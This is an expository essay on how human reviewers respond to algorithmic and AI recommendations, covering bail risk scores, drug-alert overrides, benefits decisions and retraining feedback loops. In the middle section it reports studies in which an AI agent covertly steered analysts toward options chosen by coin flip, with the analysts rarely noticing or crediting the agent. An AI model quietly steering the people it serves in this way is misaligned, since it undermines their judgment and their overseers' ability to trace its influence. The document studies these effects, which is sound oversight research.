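The model produces a rationale of this sort in the same way as its recommendation, by generating likely text, so it can write a fluent defence of a bad recommendation as easily as of a good one. The rationale is therefore not a record of how the model reached its recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a second paper on the experiment, reports that evaluators made better decisions with AI than without it, but that adding rationales made them follow the AI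 more often without further improving their decisions.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a revised, more critical version of the research found that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly rejects a bad recommendation. Evaluators with rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's view is only a substitute for ground truth, since experts can also misjudge an unusual idea, but it gives some reason to think that the additional compliance was harmful and not just the result of good arguments persuading evaluators.

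Evaluators who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on a factual criterion were more likely to override the recommendation, especially if they had a rationale to examine. The rationale may have given them a claim they could check, but it is equally possible that evaluators who already disagreed went looking for support for their view.

AI-written rationales also create a problem for justification prompts. An office might require reasons for every decision so that agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort. But if the screen already displays a paragraph supporting the recommendation, a reviewer who agrees can copy it, while one who disagrees has to write their own. In the earlier formula, a falls almost to zero and d does not, so the threshold for overriding rises again. Hiding the rationale until the reviewer has written something would avoid this, but reviews would take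 longer.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared reviewers who had to justify overriding an AI with reviewers who did not, and no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so either. The accountability studies mostly made people answerable for their overall performance, the bug experiment had no recommendation to override, and the judgment-first trials asked for an answer but not for reasons. Polish job centres required staff to justify overrides until 2019, and Kentucky's bail courts still require this of judges, but the Polish ministry never tried its system without the requirement.

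An office could run a simple experiment to test whether asking reviewers for reasons changes their decisions. It would randomly divide its reviewers into four groups. One group would give reasons for overrides, one for acceptances, one for both and one for neither. The office would have to count correct and wrong overrides separately.

The main obstacle to testing this is the number of cases needed. Reviewers in the invented benefits office override about 26% of wrong recommendations. An experiment would need about 400 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Since the system is wrong in 9% of cases, each group would need roughly 4,500 ordinary applications, and somewhat more because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar. Planting errors would reduce this number considerably.

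## What written reasons reveal about a decision

Even if a justification prompt has no effect on a decision, it leaves a written reason that a manager, an auditor or a court can read later. That reason may not be why the reviewer made the decision. For example, a benefits reviewer might refuse an application because the system recommended refusal, and only then look for a reason to enter, such as "income above the limit in March". Someone reading this later would naturally assume that the reviewer looked at the March payslip and refused because the applicant earned too much.

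The word "reason" has three meanings here. A motivating reason is what led the reviewer to the decision, which in the second case is the system's recommendation. A stated reason is what the reviewer wrote. A justifying reason is a fact that would support the decision regardless of who made it, such as a payslip that puts the applicant over the limit.

An applicant who appeals mainly needs to know whether a justifying reason exists. If the applicant's income was over the limit, the refusal was correct, however carelessly the reviewer reached it. An office that wants to know whether its staff catch errors has only the stated reason, but it needs the motivating reason, because a reviewer who refuses an application relying only on the system's output will do the same when the payslip proves the applicant eligible.

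A person can give a false account of their motives without lying. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. These are good reasons for a valuation, but they cannot explain why the agents' answers changed with a price the researchers had made up.

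A sound justification also doesn't show what led a person to a decision. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Stanford researchers gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Yet when independent human experts reviewed the methods in the agents' reports, 78% of the reports were passed by a majority of the reviewers.

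### Coding and checking reasons

Before an office can count thousands of written reasons, it has to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. The benefits office might use "cites a document", "mentions the system", "general statement" and "no usable content". Two people should code the same sample separately to check that they understand the categories the same way.

The percentage of reasons on which they agree can be misleading, since two coders who put almost everything in one category will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

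kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide that 80% of reasons cite a document. If they applied the label at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of reasons. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. High agreement means that the coders share a rule, but the rule may be a poor guide to motives. For example, both could wrongly take "income above the limit" as proof that the reviewer had read the payslip.

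Software can also measure how much of a reason's wording matches the system's text on the reviewer's screen. This needs a baseline, because two people who describe the same payslip will use many of the same words. For that baseline, the office could use reasons from reviewers who decided the same case without seeing the system's text. Even then, a reviewer who has checked the file and agrees may copy a sentence to save time.

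Stock phrases are easier to find. A phrase that appears in 300 files may still be a sound reason, since all 300 applicants may have earned too much. A useful test is whether the phrase would fit the opposite decision equally well. "Income above the limit in March" could only support a refusal, but "evidence reviewed" could accompany a refusal or a payment, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

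If a written reason names a fact, such as what a March payslip shows, someone can check it against the case file. This mostly tests whether the reason justifies the decision, since the payslip may support a refusal that the reviewer made without opening it. A mismatch is more informative, because if the file contains no March payslip, the reviewer either misread something or did not get the reason from the file.

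### What doctors enter when they override an alert

Hospitals have collected millions of reasons from doctors who override drug-safety alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from June 2015 to December 2017. The software followed fixed rules and produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For each override, they had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation.

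| Entry | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician Approved Override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No Overridden Reason Selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Other menu options | 459,209 | 10.9% |
| Typed explanation | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The menu of override reasons included an option to select no reason. The most common choice was hardly more informative, since it only repeated that a physician had overridden the alert. These two entries accounted for 81% of the overrides. Of the typed explanations, 68% were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

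The third entry, "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction", at least refers to something specific, but doctors chose it 329,606 times while overriding only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts. An auditor could therefore tell from the totals, without opening any patient's file, that doctors chose it for at least 19,510 alerts about something else.

An override with an empty reason could still be appropriate. Two assessors checked 307 overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. In a pilot, their kappa for this judgement was 0.71. The sample included similar numbers of most kinds of alert, so 79% is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole, where four alerts in five warned of a duplicate drug. Many overrides of duplicate-drug alerts needed no explanation. For example, a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set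 off several of these alerts at once. But the assessors judged only 62% of the overrides of drug-allergy alerts appropriate, and a wrong decision there could cause anaphylactic shock. Log entries such as "Physician Approved Override" do not help a hospital find the inappropriate overrides.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined alerts about drug interactions in 36 American primary-care practices from 2009 to 2011. A doctor who overrode a serious alert had to choose a reason from a menu, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". These are claims about the patient or promises to act, so the researchers could compare them with the patient's record.

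The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate because the two drugs together were too dangerous. In 45 of these, the danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure. The 32% rate comes from the heaviest overriders and may differ among ordinary prescribers. They then checked whether the records supported the reasons given for the remaining 338 overrides. A second reviewer repeated the check on 80 of them, with a kappa of 0.84 for agreement.

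| Reason selected | Overrides checked | Supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

The researchers found support in the records more often for doctors who gave no reason than for those who promised to monitor the patient. But the standards differed. A promise to monitor counted only if the doctor ordered the right test in time, while a blank counted if the researchers could find any potential reason in the notes, which may not have been the doctor's own. Some doctors may also have meant to order a test and then forgotten. Still, monitoring was supposed to make the combination safe, so a hospital that accepted this reason without checking would have believed that 78 patients were getting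 tests they never had.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

No record can show why these doctors decided as they did. An experimenter can find out more by controlling one of the influences on a decision. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a study with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

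The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory service for its members or end it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the board had not defined productivity, and each of four choices about method could move the estimate by several percentage points. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

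| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time | Compare levels and adjust for other differences |
| Farms to assess | Farms enrolled in the service | All members' farms |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | By production |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

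They chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched the coin flip about 50% of the time. They overrode the agent in 14% of choices, and if that rate was the same whichever option it favoured, pass-through was:

1 − 0.14 − 0.14 = 0.72

This matches the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. Because the agent's preferences were random, the figure measures influence and not just agreement. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and the agent's random preference matched that option half the time, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86% agreement rate.

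The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final advice to the board. This raised the share of analysts who gave that advice by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the analysts' verdicts for or against expansion, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common verdict. This exploratory result suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion without arguing for it directly.

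When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) explains that analysts counted toward the 77% if they repeated even one argument. A single mention of the agent would likewise have been enough to count toward the 15%. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final advice as more their own than the agent's.

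The request for a justification may partly explain the omission. A scientist asked to justify a statistical method will naturally describe its advantages and rarely mention the colleague who suggested it. "Which options did you consider, and who proposed them?" would be a better question about motives, though the estate agents' denials are a reason to doubt the answers. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

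The doctors in Riyadh gave obviously empty reasons, which any quality check would have rejected. The analysts gave relevant arguments in full sentences, which would have passed. Yet their answers showed no more than a blank would have about the system's influence, which only the coin flip revealed.

### How far the trial's results extend

Both options in the trial were defensible, so there was no ground truth and following the agent was not a mistake. The 86% is therefore not evidence that the analysts would have accepted bad advice. The sample was also only about 50 people, so the 15% who mentioned the agent were seven or eight people, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

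KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists further limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, so it protects less than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the results. The study used one task, with synthetic data, in a field new to the analysts. Almost a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis.

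The researchers had also told the agent to take a side. Without that instruction, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Analysts who all used this agent would then tend to hear the same side of each question. A manager who received similar reasons from ten of them could easily mistake the agent's preference for agreement among ten experts.

The analysts would not necessarily have done better without AI. The researchers recruited 61 people, 11 of whom chose to work without it. IT之家 reports serious flaws in the methods or code of 55% of the analyses done without AI (about six of 11), compared with 6% of those done with it (about three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because the 11 chose their own group, they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Still, the agent may well have prevented many coding errors while also settling questions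 that had no right answer.

### Persuasion or deference

People may repeat an argument because it persuaded them. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for a reasonable option. An analyst who hears a good argument for measuring yield per hectare, thinks about it and agrees has not deferred to anyone. When asked for a justification, that analyst can repeat the argument and accurately report their own reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave this possibility open, writing that the agent settled most of the analysis whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

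The objection is a good one, but the coin flip limits how much it can explain. Most analysts chose the option their agent argued for, whether that was yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. If they had weighed both cases, they should have tended towards the same option whichever one the agent favoured. At best, then, most were persuaded by the only case they had heard. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts did have a view of their own and the agent disagreed with it, 60% switched. That could also be persuasion, since the agent may have raised a point they had missed.

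The difference affects what happens when the system is wrong. A reviewer who responds to arguments has some chance of rejecting a bad one, while a reviewer who defers will accept the recommendation however poor the argument. The trial cannot separate them, because its agent always supplied a preference and an argument together. A further trial could vary the two independently:

| What the agent provides | Pass-through if arguments persuade | Pass-through if analysts defer |
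|---|---|---|
| A preference with no argument | Low | High |
| A preference, with equally good arguments for both options | Low | High |
| A preference, with an argument that the data contradict | Low | High |
| A good argument for one option, with no stated preference | High | Low |

A coin flip would again determine which option the agent favoured or argued for. The second row is probably the most useful, because it changes the original trial least. If pass-through fell from 72 points to 10 when analysts heard both sides, the one-sided argument had caused most of it. If it stayed near 72, analysts were following the preference itself. The last row is harder to interpret, since analysts may guess that an agent which argues for one option also prefers it. Presenting the argument in a printed briefing with no named author would reduce this problem.

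Two other studies used parts of this design. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separated an AI adviser's decision from its reasons. Participants compared advisers that matched their values in both, in the decision alone, or in the reasons alone. The study measured which adviser participants preferred, but not what they themselves decided.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) varied the quality of the advice. Clinicians treated hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. The researchers compared how often clinicians' decisions matched good and poor advice when they saw it and when they didn't. Like the hidden recommendations in Dane County, the unaided cases show how often decisions would have matched the advice anyway. If seeing the advice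 raises agreement equally for good and poor advice, the clinicians are probably deferring to it, whereas a larger rise for good advice would suggest that they are judging its content.

Researchers can also record people's reasons while they are still deciding, which leaves less opportunity to reconstruct them afterwards. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud as they completed a data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's work. Such a recording could show whether someone had considered an alternative before the agent mentioned one. However, it takes far longer to code than a one-sentence written justification, and people may think more carefully when they have to speak,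 so the method would suit an occasional study of a benefits office better than its daily work.

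## Where overrides matter most: boundary cases

Most applications to the invented benefits office are routine, and a careful reviewer will usually agree with the system about them. Overrides are more useful in boundary cases, a term that covers three situations.

A case is near a threshold if a small change in its facts would reverse the recommendation. Suppose the office's system scores each application from 0 to 100 on how likely the applicant is to be ineligible, and recommends refusal at 50 or above. An applicant who scores 51 because of one late payslip is near the threshold.

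A case is unlike the system's past data if that data contains few similar cases. For example, a fisherman might receive a whole year's pay in March. If the system treats that payment as an ordinary month's income, it could give him a score of 97, far from the threshold, even though he is eligible.

A case is disputed as to the standard when people agree on all the facts but disagree about the right decision. One applicant shares a flat with her former husband, but they buy their food separately. Whether his wages count depends on what "household" means, and two experienced reviewers could give different answers.

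Reviewers need different things in each situation. Another document might settle the application that scored 51. For the fisherman, the reviewer has to set the score aside and work out his income by hand. The household question has no correct answer until someone with authority decides what "household" means, so more documents would not settle it.

Overrides are easiest to get right near a threshold. If the scores are accurate, 45% of applicants who score 45 are ineligible, so the system's recommendation to pay them is wrong almost half the time. To correct as many errors as they introduce, reviewers need to override wrong recommendations at 1.2 times the rate of right ones (0.55 / 0.45), compared with about ten times across all the office's cases. Reviewers with even slightly useful extra information could therefore improve these decisions.

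### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

A cutoff turns a small difference in scores into opposite recommendations. Applicants who score 49 and 51 may be almost identical, but the system recommends paying one and refusing the other. This is hard on the second applicant, but useful to researchers. Since reviewers would probably have treated the two groups alike without a recommendation, any large difference in their decisions is likely to be its effect:

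effect at the cutoff = refusal rate just above − refusal rate just below

If reviewers refuse 70% of applicants just above the cutoff for a refusal recommendation and 30% of those just below it, the recommendation raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. Statisticians call this comparison regression discontinuity. It removes most of the agreement that would have happened without the recommendation, which inflates ordinary pass-through, and it doesn't require randomised recommendations.

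The method measures the effect only for cases close to the cutoff. It fails if something else also changes at the cutoff, or if staff can move people across it. Polish counsellors sometimes chose answers to influence a person's profile, so people just inside a more generous profile might have been the ones counsellors most wanted to help.

### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky has used formulas to assess the risk posed by arrested people since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). The version that took effect in March 2011 had 12 yes/no questions. For example, a defendant received seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for having no verified local address. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

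A court officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level, such as "moderate" or "high", but the judge did not hear the score. The judge then decided on bail within a few minutes.

In June 2011 the state made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, the relevant section of the statute, a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant on a promise to return or on a bond that requires no money up front. In practice, judges could still demand money if they gave a reason, which could be as short as telling the officer "flight risk". There was no default for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level.

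Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright reconstructed each defendant's score from court records to compare defendants who scored just below 14 with those who scored at or just above it.

| Cutoff | What differs across it after the law | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
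|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only part of the 12.7-point gap is due to the recommendation. For defendants just below the cutoff, judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and about 40% of these defendants had a felony conviction, compared with about 60% of those just above. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate at which judges released defendants with a score of 14 without money bail.

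Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level, so some of the change could come from judges hearing it for the first time. The low/moderate cutoff helps estimate how common this was, because the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. The gap there before the law was 80% of the gap after it (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases.

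If 80% of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" was already part of the earlier 6.5-point gap, the whole effect can be at most 8.1 points. The remaining 20%, or up to 1.6 points, may have been mistaken for an effect of the recommendation. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, which means it raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases.

This range is less certain than it looks because it treats the earlier gaps as exact, though they come from less than three months of data. A simpler check supports the main finding. People with a score of zero who were arrested for a misdemeanour were obviously low risk, so judges should have learned almost nothing from hearing the risk level. Yet these defendants' rate of release without money bail, which was 66% before the law, rose afterwards by about 15 percentage points relative to that of high-risk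 defendants.

The recommendation also influenced decisions away from the boundary. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, although some of that rise may be due to judges newly hearing the risk level. At a score of 13, the rise was smaller, about 10 percentage points, but proportionally larger because judges had previously released so few of those defendants without money bail.

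### Who takes the blame

Most judges already knew the risk level, so it is not obvious why a recommendation based on it would change their decisions. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who takes the blame. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a judge has detained someone unnecessarily.

In Albright's model, a judge weighs two costs to their own reputation. Let p be the chance that a released defendant misses court or commits a new offence, and M the cost to the judge if that happens. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge releases the defendant without money bail if:

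p × M < d × D

Suppose d × D is 1 and M is 10, so the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 10%. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and M falls to 8, the limit rises to 12.5% and the judge becomes more lenient, even though their estimate of each person's risk hasn't changed.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Judges may have become more lenient because they thought the law obliged them to, or because they took the default as a sign of how much risk the legislature would accept. Albright cites a report that judges in New York routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. They may have said this because it was true or to avoid blame.

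Risk scores can also provide cover for harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they selectively cited scores to legitimise punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. This supports the idea that judges care about having something to point to. But a judge who cites a score only when it suits them may have already made the decision, in which case the score changed only the stated reason.

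### Frequent overrides and strong influence

The same reform looks like a failure in Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) figures. The default was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the median Kentucky judge did so only 37% of the time, overriding the default in about two-thirds of cases. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

These findings are compatible, because an override rate does not show what judges would have done without the recommendation. After the law, judges overrode the recommendation and demanded money bail from about 71% of defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, and released the other 29% without it. Albright's estimates imply that without the recommendation, judges would have demanded money bail in 76% to 78% of the same cases. The recommendation therefore changed roughly one decision in twenty, which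 is a large increase in leniency for a group that judges would otherwise have released without money bail only 22% to 24% of the time.

Judges overrode the default so often partly because the legislature had set it far from existing practice. It applied to 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A cutoff of 4 instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges would then probably have overridden the default much less often, and the law would have changed very little.

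The reform had less effect on who got out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its original level within a couple of years. If judges had always followed the default, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points. Many defendants were already paying to get out, so some of the additional lenient decisions probably saved people money without changing whether they stayed in jail.

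### Separating the default from the duty to give reasons

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the default. This requirement and the default began on the same day for the same defendants, so Albright's comparison cannot separate their effects. The 30% to 40% increase is their combined effect, and the default alone might have had a smaller one.

The effort of giving a reason probably mattered little, since a few extra words on a telephone call take seconds. But a judge who has to say "flight risk" to a court officer also takes personal responsibility for departing from the default. If judges were worried about blame, having to give even a short reason might have discouraged some of them from doing so.

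The reform included a stricter duty for some drug charges, which also took effect on June 8, 2011. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), courts had to release people facing these charges unless they found a flight risk or a danger, and had to document any refusal in a written order. The duty depended on the charge and not on the risk score, so it is unlikely to explain a jump at 14 points. Comparing these cases with others would not isolate the effect of requiring written reasons, because the charges differ and the drug default also covers high-risk defendants. A state could measure that effect by introducing a default everywhere but requiring written reasons only in randomly chosen counties.

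### Whether people add most value on unusual cases

Kentucky's cutoff gives good evidence about cases near a threshold. But people who argue that human reviewers add most value on unusual cases usually mean cases like the fisherman's, which the system's designers did not anticipate. Their argument holds only if someone recognises that the case is unusual, and the reviewer has relevant knowledge that the system lacks and uses it well.

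In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how this works in German consumer lending. They held a discussion with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software applied fixed rules to an applicant's finances and showed a green light for approval, red for rejection or yellow if the result was unclear.

One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start receiving his pension in ten months. The payment was easily enough to live on until then, but the software recorded that he had no income. Another interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. An employee understood their situation and processed the application by hand. Züger and colleagues call this a "special case handling role", which they distinguish from correcting an error in the system's output.

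Advisers could recognise these cases because they were talking to the customers. An online form may not give applicants anywhere to explain a severance payment, so the bank may never learn about it. Staff also need to know what the software takes into account. Many did not, and some called it AI although it only applied fixed rules. An adviser who wrongly assumes that the software has considered a severance payment has no reason to step in.

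Knowing more than the software doesn't guarantee a better decision. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher recalled a bank representative saying that the bank would reject a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. These employees were using information that the software lacked, as were the bail judges who detained people for having no telephone number.

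The severance case is more convincing because the adviser only has to compare the payment with ten months of living costs, which anyone can check. It is much harder to say what one past default implies about another company in the same sector. An unusual case may be as new to the reviewer as to the system, so experience with ordinary loans may be a poor guide. Overrides are therefore best suited to cases where the system has missed a specific fact that clearly bears on the decision. The workers on the child-maltreatment hotline could likewise open the original records when the displayed scores were wrong.

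Interviewees in the lending study described exceptions that seemed sensible, but nobody tracked whether the customers repaid the loans. A bank could compare repayment on manually approved loans with repayment on ordinary loans of similar size.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A system can sometimes identify difficult cases itself. When the German lenders' software displayed a yellow light, the adviser sent the application to a risk analyst, who considered additional criteria and could decide largely independently. Züger and colleagues recommend such escalation for other complex decisions. Some AI systems go further and abstain, giving no recommendation when they are too uncertain.

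Suppose the benefits system stopped giving recommendations for the 150 applications with scores between 30 and 70, and reviewers read only those. Suppose also that 60 of the system's 90 errors would have been in this group, leaving 30 in the other 850 applications. If reviewers judged their 150 with 80% accuracy, they would make 30 errors. The office would then decide 94% of cases correctly, compared with 91.8% when reviewers checked everything. Reviewers would also have more than six times as long for each file.

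However, the 30 confident errors would reach applicants unreviewed. Having reviewers check those 850 recommendations as well might make things worse. If they overrode 25.6% of the wrong ones and 1.6% of the right ones, as they did before, they would correct about 8 errors and introduce about 13. Their override rate would also fall from 3.8% to about 2.5%, because most of the wrong recommendations would be outside this group.

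A system has trouble detecting its own confident errors because it estimates its uncertainty from the same information it uses to make the recommendation. The application from the man with the severance payment would not necessarily have triggered a yellow light, because the software had no record of the payment and an applicant with no income is easy to reject. The fisherman's score of 97 would not send his application to a reviewer either.

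Language models can also fail to abstain when information is missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed details from medical questions and asked people whether a model should still answer. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where people thought it should. When it did abstain, they agreed 71% of the time. People thought abstention was right in 78% of all the cases, so a model that abstained at random would have done about as well, although the paper interprets the 71% as a sign that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 cases and seven abstentions, which would be too few to say much about when the model abstains.

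Abstaining can cause errors even when the AI's prediction would have been wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which some clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions and others saw that the AI had abstained. Abstaining reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more cases that needed attention (false negatives), possibly because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. An office could reduce this risk by stating why the system made no recommendation.

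Abstention can also change how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw an AI's advice and could then change their choice. For roughly half of them, the AI always gave advice. The others learned that it would advise them only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available". Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions.

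| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised: later advice accepted | AI sometimes abstained: later advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (top 30% of self-ratings) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Less expert | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among less expert participants was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. Among self-rated experts whose own first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always gave advice, but held up when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating constant advice tires experts, and that abstention gives them some relief. Experts did report less mental effort with the abstaining AI, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

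The experiment does not test whether sending hard cases to people improves decisions, because the AI abstained at random and its advice was always good. In a real office, experts who became more receptive to advice might also accept more of the AI's confident errors. Less expert reviewers might reject more good recommendations if abstention made them slightly more reluctant to accept them.

An office that routes cases by uncertainty therefore needs other ways to find the ones its scores miss:

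| Boundary case | Does an uncertain score identify it? | Another way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Near a threshold | Usually | Little else needed |
| Unlike past data | Often not | Compare its facts with past cases, and let staff and applicants flag it |
| Disputed as to the standard | Only if past decisions conflict | Keep a list of unresolved questions, such as what counts as a household |

The office should also have someone read a random sample of the confident cases. A 5% sample of the 850 would be about 43 files, with only one or two errors among them. Estimating the error rate precisely would take many months of sampling, and most of the mistakes would still get through. But random sampling can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, including ones that the system's uncertainty scores would never reveal.

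## How reviewers and systems change each other over time

An office that finds a new kind of error in its random samples will usually want to change the system. The changed system makes different recommendations, and reviewers who work with it for months may start to read files differently. In this cycle, called a co-regulation loop, reviewers' overrides and reasons change the system, and its outputs change the reviewers.

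The term "co-regulation" can mislead, because in law it means rules for which the state and an industry share responsibility. Researchers who study the cycle more often call it a feedback loop or human-AI coevolution. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. The paper describes a simulation of police patrols in which software sent officers to the districts with the most predicted crime. The officers recorded more crime there because they were present to see it, and the software used those records to send more officers to the same districts.

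*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter their own surroundings, describes a category called the "ML model feedback loop", in which a model's training data depend on decisions that followed its earlier predictions. In a benefits office, a reviewer makes those decisions, so overrides can change the system through the data it is later trained on. The reviewer can also change after months of seeing recommendations, and designers can adapt the recommendations to the response they expect.

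### Retraining on final decisions

Suppose the office retrains its system every year on recent case records. The records contain final decisions, which reviewers made after they saw the old system's recommendations. As before, e is the system's error rate, and c and w are the shares of wrong and right recommendations that reviewers override. If the new system reproduces the final decisions exactly, its error rate is:

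new error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The first term is the errors that reviewers missed, and the second is the errors that they introduced. The error rate stops changing when reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct, so that e × c = (1 − e) × w. Solving for e gives:

final error rate = w / (c + w)

In the invented benefits office, c is 23/90 and w is 15/910. The second column below uses those figures, and the third shows what would happen if reviewers instead overrode 5% of correct recommendations.

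| Version of the system | Errors if w = 15/910 | Errors if w = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| After one retraining | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| After two | 7.6% | 12.8% |
| After three | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Eventually | 6.1% | 16.4% |

The final error rate does not depend on the original one. With the office's actual reviewers, a system that was wrong 30% of the time and one that was wrong 2% of the time would both end up wrong 6.1% of the time. At that point half of all overrides are correct, so review no longer changes accuracy.

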